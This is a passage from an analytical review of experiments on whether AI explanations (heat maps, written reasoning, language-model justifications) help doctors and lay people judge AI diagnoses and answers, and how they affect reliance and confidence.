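The trial of the voice assistant suggests how often doctors match an AI's wrong diagnoses by coincidence. Cusacovich and colleagues also ran the assistant in the background of consultations without AI support. When it was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched one of its hidden suggestions 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% when the suggestions were visible, a difference that could still be chance (P = 0.09). If radiologists are similar, many of the matches with GPT-4's wrong diagnoses in the reasoning and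 bare-diagnosis groups could be coincidences. The list had more wrong first answers than the other formats, and some of those cases may have been especially easy to get wrong in the same way. Comparing each format with the no-AI group's answers to the same cases would separate coincidence from GPT-4's influence.

### Earlier experiments with image-reading AI

Before language models became common in medicine, researchers tested explanations from AI systems that read X-rays. These systems are much simpler than today's models. But unlike the radiology study, the experiments gave participants equally good predictions with and without the explanation, so a gain in accuracy can't come from better predictions.

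Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. When clinicians saw an ordinary model's predictions with image-based explanations, their accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline. The explanations accounted for about 1.5 points of that gain, and the predictions for the rest.

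Jabbour and colleagues also showed the clinicians deliberately biased models. For one of these, the explanation highlighted signs of low bone density in patients over 80, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. The clinicians' accuracy fell seriously with the biased models, and the explanations did not help them recover, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The result is discouraging because the explanations were faithful in the way that matters most. They highlighted the irrelevant feature, so a clinician who understood them could have discarded the prediction. But the explanation was only a coloured patch over the bones, and clinicians had to work out for themselves that the model was treating old age as a sign of disease.

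*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heat maps with written explanations. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each looked at 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: no explanation, a heat map of the regions that had influenced the AI, a written explanation, or both. For each X-ray, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or absent. The AI was right 70% of the time. The written explanations were strictly post-hoc, since the system chose each finding before writing a sentence to justify it.

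Averaged over all the X-rays, the four conditions did not differ significantly, but this average combines effects that ran in opposite directions. Those effects became visible once three radiologists had scored how much of each explanation was medically correct, which gives four situations.

| | Explanation mostly wrong | Explanation mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | It can reveal the error | It can mislead |
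| AI right | It can cause needless doubt | It can convince |

An explanation can be mostly right even when the AI's conclusion is wrong. For example, it might accurately describe a cloudy area in the lung but attribute it to bleeding when the patient has an infection. With written explanations of this kind, participants agreed with the wrong finding 10.1% more often than with no explanation.

Text alone was the riskiest format. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. With text, they agreed with the AI somewhat more often whether the AI was right or wrong, so they gained roughly as much when it was right as they lost when it was wrong. They also liked text best. They thought the system with heat maps was considerably less accurate than the one with text, although Kayser and colleagues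 had made all four systems equally accurate.

Heat maps and text together worked best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the answer (the "reveal" and "convince" situations). In those situations the combination made participants more accurate than no explanation did, though the paper gives the gain as 4.3 points in one passage and 6.3 in another. This is some of the better evidence that an explanation can help clinicians judge when to accept an answer. When the two didn't match, explanations tended to make participants less accurate than having none, and a clinician cannot know in advance whether a good explanation goes with a right answer or a wrong one.

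### When more agreement pays off

The clearest benefit from a fair comparison comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), in which 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. All received the same AI score for each image, and about half also saw a heat map. The heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, a gain of 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of images with lesions that radiologists identify and the share of healthy images they clear. It gives both equal weight even though only seven of the 50 images had lesions.

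The radiologists caught 90.4% of lesions in both groups, so the gain from the heat maps must have come from healthy images. Based on the averages, the share of healthy images that they wrongly flagged fell from about 32% to 23%. That is worthwhile because it spares some patients an unnecessary CT scan, but it doesn't help radiologists catch cancers they would have missed.

The heat maps also made the radiologists more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. With heat maps, they followed 82.1% of its correct predictions, up from 72.4% without them, but overruled only 50.8% of its wrong ones, down from 57.7%. In the study's other experiment, factory workers inspecting circuit boards overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions with heat maps and 86.4% without. Senoner and colleagues write that people with explanations were more likely to follow accurate predictions and to overrule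 wrong ones, but only the factory workers overruled more wrong ones.

Agreeing more often paid off because the AI was nearly always right. Its published scores imply that it was right on 45 of the 50 images and wrong on five. The net effect of the heat maps on the number of right decisions per radiologist was

45 × (0.821 − 0.724) − 5 × (0.577 − 0.508) ≈ 4.4 − 0.3 = 4.1

If both rates stayed the same, heat maps would have increased the number of right decisions with any AI that was right more than about 42% of the time, which includes nearly every system a hospital would use. But this calculation counts every mistake equally, and avoiding four false alarms does not make up for missing a cancer. In this experiment, heat maps also made radiologists less accurate on the images the AI got wrong, where the radiologist was the only safeguard.

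This is the same trade-off as with the hypothetical 100 patients at the start, but with a more favourable mix of cases. The radiologists still did not make full use of the AI's advice. Counting every image equally, they were right about 79% of the time with heat maps, while the AI alone was right 90% of the time. But the AI missed two of the seven lesions, while the radiologists missed fewer than one on average, so replacing them with the AI would have led to fewer false alarms but more missed lesions.

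### Why the results differ

The table sets the four experiments side by side. For wrong advice, it shows how often clinicians followed it without and with the explanation.

| Experiment | Explanation | AI right | Effect of the explanation on accuracy | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Highlighted X-rays | Varied, with some models deliberately biased | About +1.5 points with the ordinary model | Explanations did not undo the harm from biased models |
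| Kayser and colleagues | Text | 70% | No significant difference | More often with text than with heat maps |
| Senoner and colleagues | Heat maps | 90% | +4.7 points | 42% → 49% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step text | 75% without reasoning, 80% with it | +7.2 points, partly from better advice | 28% → 30% |

The AI's accuracy explains much of the difference between studies, since the experiments that found clear gains used the more reliable systems. Kayser and colleagues used a less reliable one and chose their X-rays so that good and bad explanations were about equally common. Their participants therefore probably saw convincing explanations of wrong answers more often than a clinician normally would. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the gain for ordinary models in the hospital study was small because participants also saw biased models and may have learned to distrust the explanations.

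The choice of which advice to test can also affect results in the opposite direction. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which physicians did better when the advice came with the relevant area marked on the X-ray. The published paper's title says that they benefited from "correct" advice. An accurate mark can be expected to help when the advice is right, but this finding doesn't show what happens when the advice is wrong.

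The form of the explanation also matters, probably because some forms are easier for a clinician to check. A heat map marks one spot on an image the radiologist is already looking at, and in the lesion experiment it took no extra time. Text has to be read and compared with the image, and Kayser and colleagues found that decisions took 43 seconds with text and 36 without. A false statement in fluent prose is also harder to notice than a coloured patch outside the lungs. But the hospital clinicians saw such patches and weren't helped by them, so ease of checking may help only people who know what a misplaced highlight means.

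Written reasoning seems more useful when clinicians have to come up with a diagnosis than when they have to accept or reject one. In the X-ray experiment with text, participants only decided whether a named finding was present, so the explanation could do little except give reasons for it. The radiologists who typed their own diagnoses could learn facts from GPT-4's text, for instance that long-standing blindness in one eye can point to a hidden melanoma. This would fit their results, in which the reasoning helped them accept right answers but not reject wrong ones. The role of the task is only a conjecture, because the two experiments also differed in the participants' expertise and the quality of the AI. Written explanations added little to clinicians' accuracy in a dermatology experiment that DHInsights reports, so the benefit is not general.

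None of these experiments tested a current model. A newer one would probably be right more often, which would make the effect of explanations on wrong answers harder to measure. If a model is right 95% of the time, a set of 20 cases like the radiologists' would contain about one wrong answer. Researchers would have to add errors deliberately or use hundreds of cases to find out whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong answers.

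## Are experts and lay people affected differently?

A doctor can check a written explanation against medical knowledge, but a lay person asking a chatbot about a mole mostly has to judge the explanation by how sensible it sounds. One would therefore expect explanations to mislead lay people more than doctors. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports this pattern from two large experiments. The paper has fairly good evidence on lay people but only weak evidence that doctors resist the AI's errors.

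### How the dermatology experiments worked

In one experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice typed their top three diagnoses for each photograph, as did 320 medical students. Everyone saw 12 images, and the AI was right on ten of them for the lay people and on nine or ten for the physicians.

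The AI was an image classifier the researchers had trained. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays: only the prediction and the classifier's confidence, a heat map, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation. They also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Some answered alone first, while others saw the advice from the start and later reviewed their answers with it hidden.

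GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote the explanations. Xu and colleagues gave it the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain the diagnosis in short bullet points. They gave it no information about how the classifier had reached its prediction, so its reasons could not have been the classifier's own. They also told it to list only criteria it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made the text sound more confident.

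In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but benign mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation supported the wrong diagnosis with remarks such as "The shape of one half does not match the other half". GPT-4V rarely described signs that were absent from the image, but it often cited criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly.

### Lay people followed the AI more when it came with text

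The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when participants who had first answered alone saw the AI's advice.

| Display | Lay people, all images | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
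| Language model text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

For lay people, text explanations produced both the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. The gap between the two was 34.5 points with text explanations and 23.2 with the bare prediction, a significant difference (p = 0.032). Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was significant on its own (p = 0.18 and 0.11). Text explanations therefore fairly clearly made lay people follow the AI more, but it is less clear how much harm they did when the AI was wrong.

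In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says wrong advice hurts lay people more than right advice helps them. That is true per image, partly because the lay participants were right 69.7% of the time on their own and so had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If the changes in the table held for other systems, lay people would be more accurate overall with text than with the bare prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

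As with the heat maps for lung lesions, the gain came from fewer false alarms. With AI advice, lay people got better at recognising harmless moles by 11.1 points, but the 0.5-point change in recognising melanomas was well within chance. A lay person who reads a plausible text describing a melanoma as harmless may never see a doctor about it.

Lay people also seem to have been poor judges of the text explanations. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but they rated the explanation poor, text still improved lay people's accuracy by roughly 11 points more than heat maps and 9 points more than similar images.

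Text explanations raised lay people's confidence by 1.9 points on average, the same as the prediction alone. DHInsights reports that text explanations frequently made people more confident in wrong answers. The preprint's evidence for this is indirect. When the AI was wrong, confidence predicted accuracy less well among people who saw text explanations than among those who saw the other displays.

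### Physicians gained least from text

The displays ranked differently for physicians, who gained most from the bare prediction and least from text. They did an estimated 8.1 points worse with text than with the bare prediction, but the difference could easily be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. The result doesn't support the idea that written reasons helped these physicians, nor does it show that the reasons hurt them.

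Physicians' confidence rose by 3.5 points when the prediction came with text and by 1.8 points when it came alone. Only the rise with text was significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two rises was not significant (p = 0.32). So the experiment doesn't establish that the text, rather than the prediction, made physicians more confident.

Xu and colleagues also report that text improved physicians' calibration, which they measured as the correlation between confidence and accuracy. The correlation was 0.494 with text and 0.084 without AI. The p-value for the correlation with text implies that it was calculated from about 26 physicians, with one data point for each, so it shows that more confident physicians tended to be more accurate. Showing that any physician had "a better sense of when to be confident", as DHInsights puts it, would require comparing each physician's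 own cases with one another.

A correlation also doesn't measure general overconfidence. If every physician became 20 points more confident without becoming more accurate, the correlation would stay the same. The finding is encouraging, particularly because it held when the AI was wrong, but it is not evidence that physicians' confidence matched how often they were right.

### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

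When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* repeats this conclusion, describing expertise as a "firewall", as does *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which cites the experiment as showing that experienced physicians were more resilient.

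However, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so wrong advice could change few right answers to wrong ones. Lay people who saw text lost 21.1 points from a starting level of about 70%, or roughly three in ten of their right answers. If physicians had lost the same proportion, their accuracy would have fallen by only 3.5 points, a drop too small for the experiment to detect. When the advice was wrong, the estimated effect of text compared with the bare prediction ranges from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better. At the lower end, text would have made physicians lose most of the right answers they started with.

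Accuracy also doesn't capture cases where a physician swaps one wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis. Suppose a physician sees a photograph of a skin lymphoma, types "psoriasis", then changes the answer to eczema because the AI suggests it. The physician has followed bad advice, but the score is zero before and after. To detect this, researchers need to count how often physicians' diagnoses match the AI's wrong ones, as they did in the radiology experiment. Xu and colleagues show photographs for which physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

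The physicians also left much of the AI's right advice unused. If wrong advice did not change their accuracy, right advice must have raised it by about 32 points with the bare prediction and 22 points with text. Before seeing the right advice, they had been wrong in nearly 90% of the cases. They therefore moved the AI's correct diagnosis to first place in little more than a third of those cases with the bare prediction and a quarter with text. They were more willing to add it lower on their lists. A physician who ignored the AI completely would look perfectly resilient by this standard but would gain nothing from the AI.

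The researchers attribute the resilience to clinicians already having a diagnosis in mind and checking the AI against it. That may well describe a specialist in a familiar field, but the physicians' own diagnoses of these photographs were usually wrong, so checking the AI against them would have been a poor way to tell good advice from bad.

When the advice was wrong, the measured changes for physicians were between 0 and 2.1 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. The abstract of the published article, as listed by Stanford University, nevertheless describes physicians as "benefiting irrespective of the AI model's accuracy".

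### Why the two groups can't be compared directly

The two experiments differed in much more than the participants' training.

| | Lay people | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between melanoma and mole | Name the disease, with autocomplete from a list of 445 |
| Right without AI | 69.7% | 11.5% |
| After rejecting a wrong prediction | The only other answer is right | Hundreds of other answers remain |
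| Most that wrong advice could cost | About 70 points | About 12 points |
| Text written for | A lay person | A medical expert with basic knowledge of skin disease |

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments are not directly comparable. The lay participants had also just completed a tutorial on the standard warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and irregular borders, and the prompt told GPT-4V to use the same signs, which may have made its text especially convincing to them. Physicians might have followed the AI nearly as often as lay people did if they had been given the melanoma task. Lay people would have answered almost none of the physicians' questions correctly on their own, so the AI could hardly have lowered their accuracy on that task.

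### The comparison with medical students

The medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues report that students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Their main statistical test compares the share of "deferential" participants, those who gave no right answer on any image the AI got wrong. After adjusting for other differences, they found that this share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (interval 0.4 to 13.0).

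This measure doesn't separate deferring to the AI from not knowing the diagnosis. A physician with the average accuracy of 11.5% who never looked at the AI would still get two such images wrong 78% of the time, and would be counted as deferential. Students who knew less would be counted this way even more often, also without following the AI. The researchers adjusted for experience and knowledge of skin diseases, but only in broad categories. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that training protects people.

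In the detailed results, resilience did not consistently increase with experience, although Columbia DBMI states that it "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, those with 10 to 20 years were 16.4 points less likely to count as deferential, but those with five to ten years, or more than 20, showed no detectable difference.

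The same flaw affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5% among lay people), because people who know less are by definition more likely to fall into the deferential group. Xu concludes that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray, which is plausible but not established by this finding.

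### Does it matter who answers first?

Showing the AI's advice first made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either experiment, but it was associated with a larger share of deferential participants. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 percentage points across the four displays. Among physicians, it was largest with text, at 19.0 points, or 12.1 after adjustment.

The measure of deference is fairer here because random assignment should make the groups equally knowledgeable. But the groups were small, with an average of about 19 physicians for each combination of display and order, so an increase of 19 points amounts to about four people. None of the differences was statistically significant in either experiment. Among lay people, text had the smallest adjusted order effect of the four formats, so it was not the worst format for everyone.

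The preprint nonetheless calls the result "clear evidence" for having clinicians answer first. The data support little more than the weaker claim in the published abstract, that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

### Other evidence on expertise

A fairer test of resistance to wrong advice needs experts who are good at the task, so that the advice can lower their accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes such a test, which Dratsch and colleagues ran with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

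| Experience | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each drop reflects missing help rather than harm, because the comparison is with readings aided by right suggestions, not with unaided readings. Experience reduced the problem considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

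Two smaller experiments also found that reliance varied with training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents judged written breast imaging cases alongside a language model's risk estimates. Residents at the higher training level had about a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias, though an effect that large from 20 people is probably an overestimate. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when their decision aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Trainees relied on the aid differently from clinicians who had finished training.

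Other results suggest that a medical degree offers limited protection against wrong model answers. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong. The radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment had more than twice the average experience of Xu's physicians, but they were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses when shown reasoning than when shown none.

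Among specialists, further experience may make little difference to how much explanations help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists tried to tell melanomas from moles in 16 magnified images, a task similar to the one Xu's lay participants did. The explanations came from the classifier itself, which the researchers had trained on features that dermatologists marked. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. The gain had almost no correlation with experience (−0.08).

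The dermatologists had already seen the images once when the explanations appeared, so some of the 2.8-point gain may come from a second look. Eye tracking showed that they examined the screen more when they disagreed with the AI, which fits the idea that experts check advice against their own view. But they also did this when the AI gave predictions without explanations, so the explanations did not cause the checking.

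Experts also tend to reject good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier work in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more likely to follow bad advice. This is consistent with the unused advice in the dermatology experiment. An explanation that makes readers more likely to follow advice could therefore help an overly sceptical specialist but harm a novice, even if it changed their behaviour by the same amount.

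Less experienced doctors often have more to gain from the AI in any case. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, access to a language model system raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialists and from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists. Expert specialists did not improve significantly, probably because they were already doing well.

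Familiarity with AI, a different kind of expertise, may also matter. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that text explanations misled participants without prior AI experience in 73.3% of the cases where the AI could lead them astray, compared with 36.9% for participants with experience. But bar charts misled the experienced participants in 59.0% of such cases.

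## Do explanations raise confidence more than accuracy?

In some experiments on confidence, people rate how sure they are of their own answer, while in others they rate how likely the AI's answer is to be right. Many experiments also measure trust in the AI, which explanations can raise without raising confidence. For example, a doctor might come to trust a chatbot more without feeling any surer about a particular prescription.

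The changes in confidence and accuracy are also hard to compare in size, since ten points on a confidence slider equal ten percentage points of accuracy only if people use the slider to report probabilities. It is easier to check whether confidence rises when accuracy doesn't, and whether it rises mainly for correct answers.

### The false-trust experiment

Palod and colleagues studied people who couldn't check the AI's answers themselves. They recruited 125 high school graduates who knew some physics, chemistry and mathematics, but generally not enough for the problems, which came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

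The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the question and R1's answer. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided justification and a dual explanation. DeepSeek V3 wrote both the justifications and the dual explanations. Each dual explanation gave up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong.

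For the warfarin question, a dual explanation might give the argument about the liver, then add that ciprofloxacin can also increase bleeding. The case against an answer can be much vaguer. In the published calculus example, which R1 solved correctly, this case mostly lists mistakes that somebody could make, such as a wrong sign that would lead to option B, without pointing to any in R1's answer.

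| What participants saw | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided justification | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Dual explanation | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |

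Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted follows from accuracy and the share of right answers accepted (recall):

wrong answers accepted = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

For dual explanations, this gives 1 + 0.677 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.469. The other rows match only approximately because some figures differ by about a point between the paper's tables.

In Palod and colleagues' table, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, and every kind of explanation lowered it. Yet they write that traces and post-hoc explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with no explanation. They attribute the high figure in the answer-only group to participants' limited knowledge. That is probably right, since pure guessing would give 50%, but participants in the other groups knew no more on average, so the explanations seem to have given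 them some basis for judging the answers.

One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. Full traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These results don't fit the abstract's description of both as "persuasive but not informative", because uninformative explanations would have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers about equally.

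People given dual explanations had the lowest false trust, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people given full traces. They were more cautious overall, rejecting about seven more wrong answers per hundred and also about seven more right ones. A hospital may want this caution for drug interactions, where accepting a wrong answer can be far worse than checking a right one.

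### What the significance tests cover

Every test in the paper compares the dual-explanation group with another group. None compares one-sided justifications with the answer alone, although the headline claim depends on that comparison. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the effect of the justifications on wrong answers accepted between a decrease of about 10 points and an increase of about 18, so they could have done some good or considerable harm.

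Two of the twelve tests on accuracy and acceptance were significant. The odds of a correct judgment were 28% lower with the answer alone than with a dual explanation (p = 0.032). The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided justification as with a dual explanation (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for twelve tests.

Both results also come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. The model's intervals are narrower than a simple comparison of the same judgments would give, which is odd because allowing for such differences normally widens them. In the raw comparison, people were 7.3 points more accurate with dual explanations than with the answer alone, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

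The experiment is therefore modest evidence that dual explanations lead people to accept fewer wrong answers than one-sided explanations do, but it isn't evidence that a one-sided explanation is worse than none.

As with the heat maps for lung lesions, which type of explanation works better depends on how often the AI is right. If people's acceptance rates for right answers and for wrong answers stayed the same, one-sided justifications would produce more correct judgments than dual explanations whenever the AI was right more than about 64% of the time.

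Participants also rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 7, but the paper reports no results for those ratings. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations made participants more confident.

### Trust without better performance

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) measured performance, confidence and trust in the same people. They had 559 US adults solve ten problems like those on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI chat beside the questions. They chose the problems so that the AI got five right. One group received only the AI's answers, another received each answer with a summary of the reasoning, and the third saw the full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to see the answer.

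| Average | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Confidence in own answers (0–100) | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Extra confidence when right (points) | 6.5 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Enjoyment and interest (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

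The comparison between the answer and the summary is the fairer one, because GPT-5 provided both. Summaries raised trust in the AI by 0.22 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.011) without raising performance. People's confidence in their own answers also rose by 2.6 points, but this could be chance.

People solved about 0.7 fewer problems with full traces than without them, but thought they had solved almost the same number. Their overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, was 26.5 points with full traces, compared with 18.9 with the answer alone. Fernandes and colleagues describe the traces as inflating people's confidence in their own performance, but the gap grew because accuracy fell.

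The traces may not have caused the drop. GPT-5's raw reasoning isn't available, so the researchers used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full-trace group. The two models scored the same on the ten problems, but participants could continue the conversation, and the smaller model may have given worse replies to follow-up questions. The button was another difference, though Fernandes and colleagues think it should have helped, since it gave people a chance to work out an answer before seeing the AI's. That is reasonable, but the difference between the models could still explain the drop.

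No format made confidence a better guide to correctness. People were only 5 to 7 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

### Length, sources and confident wording

The clearest evidence that an explanation can raise confidence without improving judgment comes from an experiment on explanation length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024). In it, 179 people estimated the probability that a language model's answer was right. They saw answers with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short explanation (24 to 34 words), or no reasons, only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" (9 words).

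People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than with none, and most confident with a long one. But long explanations did not seem to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The analysis favoured no real difference between the two conditions.

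Both figures are low partly because the study had the model express high, medium or low certainty regardless of how sure it was, so the wording was often misleading. When people read the models' ordinary explanations in another part of the study, the figure was 59–60%. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, at 75–78%, so they contained useful information that the explanations did not convey. Matching the wording to these probabilities narrowed the gap in a simulation based on participants' responses.

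The models tested were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. All are now old, and they answered only about half to two-thirds of the selected questions correctly. If a model is nearly always right, long explanations that make people trust its answers more could bring them closer to the truth on average, but wouldn't help them notice the wrong answers.

Explanations and sources both make people more confident, but they affect behaviour differently. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an invented AI called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources.

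| Added to the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers | Confidence in own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but less | Fell | Rose |

A developer who asked people only about their confidence would conclude that the two features worked equally well. Each feature also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. If a doctor stops asking questions because a wrong answer came with a tidy explanation, a confidence rating wouldn't show the harm.

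People in this experiment relied on a wrong answer less when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected reliance.

Readers can respond to both the quality and the tone of an explanation. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, had 68 people check factual claims with an AI. Correct reasoning increased trust, confidence and adoption of the AI's advice compared with incorrect reasoning, as a useful explanation should. Expressions of certainty also increased all three, while expressions of uncertainty reduced them. A model can add "I am certain" to any answer, so tone is a useful guide only if the model's expressed certainty is accurate.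 Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or on request made no detectable difference, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

### When explanations improve accuracy too

In experiments by Cohen, Feng and Bloch (2026), the effect of explanations depended on the task. On visual puzzles, where people had to complete a pattern of shapes, a language model's explanations raised people's confidence but made them no more accurate than seeing the AI's answer alone. The explanations also made people much less able to recover from the AI's errors. On LSAT logic problems, people were most accurate and recovered best from the AI's errors when they had the language model's explanations, which did better than explanations written by experts.

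This is important evidence against the view that explanations only persuade. A plausible reason for the difference is that readers can check a verbal argument line by line against the premises of a verbal problem, but have to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes before they can check it. If so, a written explanation should help more with the warfarin question than with a photograph of a mole. The chest X-ray experiment, in which text was the riskiest format, fits this prediction, but the radiologists' gains from GPT-4's written reasoning fit it less well.

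Cohen and colleagues' result on logic problems is hard to reconcile with that of Fernandes and colleagues, who used the same kind of problem and found no benefit from summaries of reasoning traces. Such summaries can leave out steps a reader needs, whereas Cohen and colleagues used explanations meant for readers. Fernandes and colleagues also chose problems on which the AI was right only half the time. Either difference might explain the conflict, and testing both kinds of text on the same problems would help to settle it.

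A much smaller study also found that accuracy and confidence rose together. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another. Explanations from a language model raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. These percentages can't be compared directly, because people rated confidence on a four-point scale. An explanation can also reveal the right answer, so the accuracy gain may have depended on how often the model was right.

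### Can physicians judge a model by its reasoning?

Physicians' impressions of a model are somewhat related to its measured ability. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the dermatology experiments) asked 37 physicians to rate how six language models and several doctors had handled nine clinical cases. The models and doctors questioned a simulated patient, gave a diagnosis with their reasons and proposed a treatment. The researchers made the writing style uniform so that polish would affect the ratings less. The physicians then ranked the analyses of each case and scored them on qualities such as logical questioning, accurate diagnosis and sound reasoning.

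The physicians generally saw models with higher medical benchmark scores as more capable, but the differences shrank towards the top of the scale. They may have found it harder to tell strong models apart, or the extra benchmark points may have reflected little that matters in a clinic. With only six models, the shape of this relationship is uncertain.

These physicians had an easier task than a doctor using a chatbot. They compared several analyses of the same case, while a doctor usually sees just one. They also judged the models' overall quality, which is different from spotting a wrong diagnosis from a generally good model. The study didn't measure whether the models' analyses made the physicians' own diagnoses more accurate.

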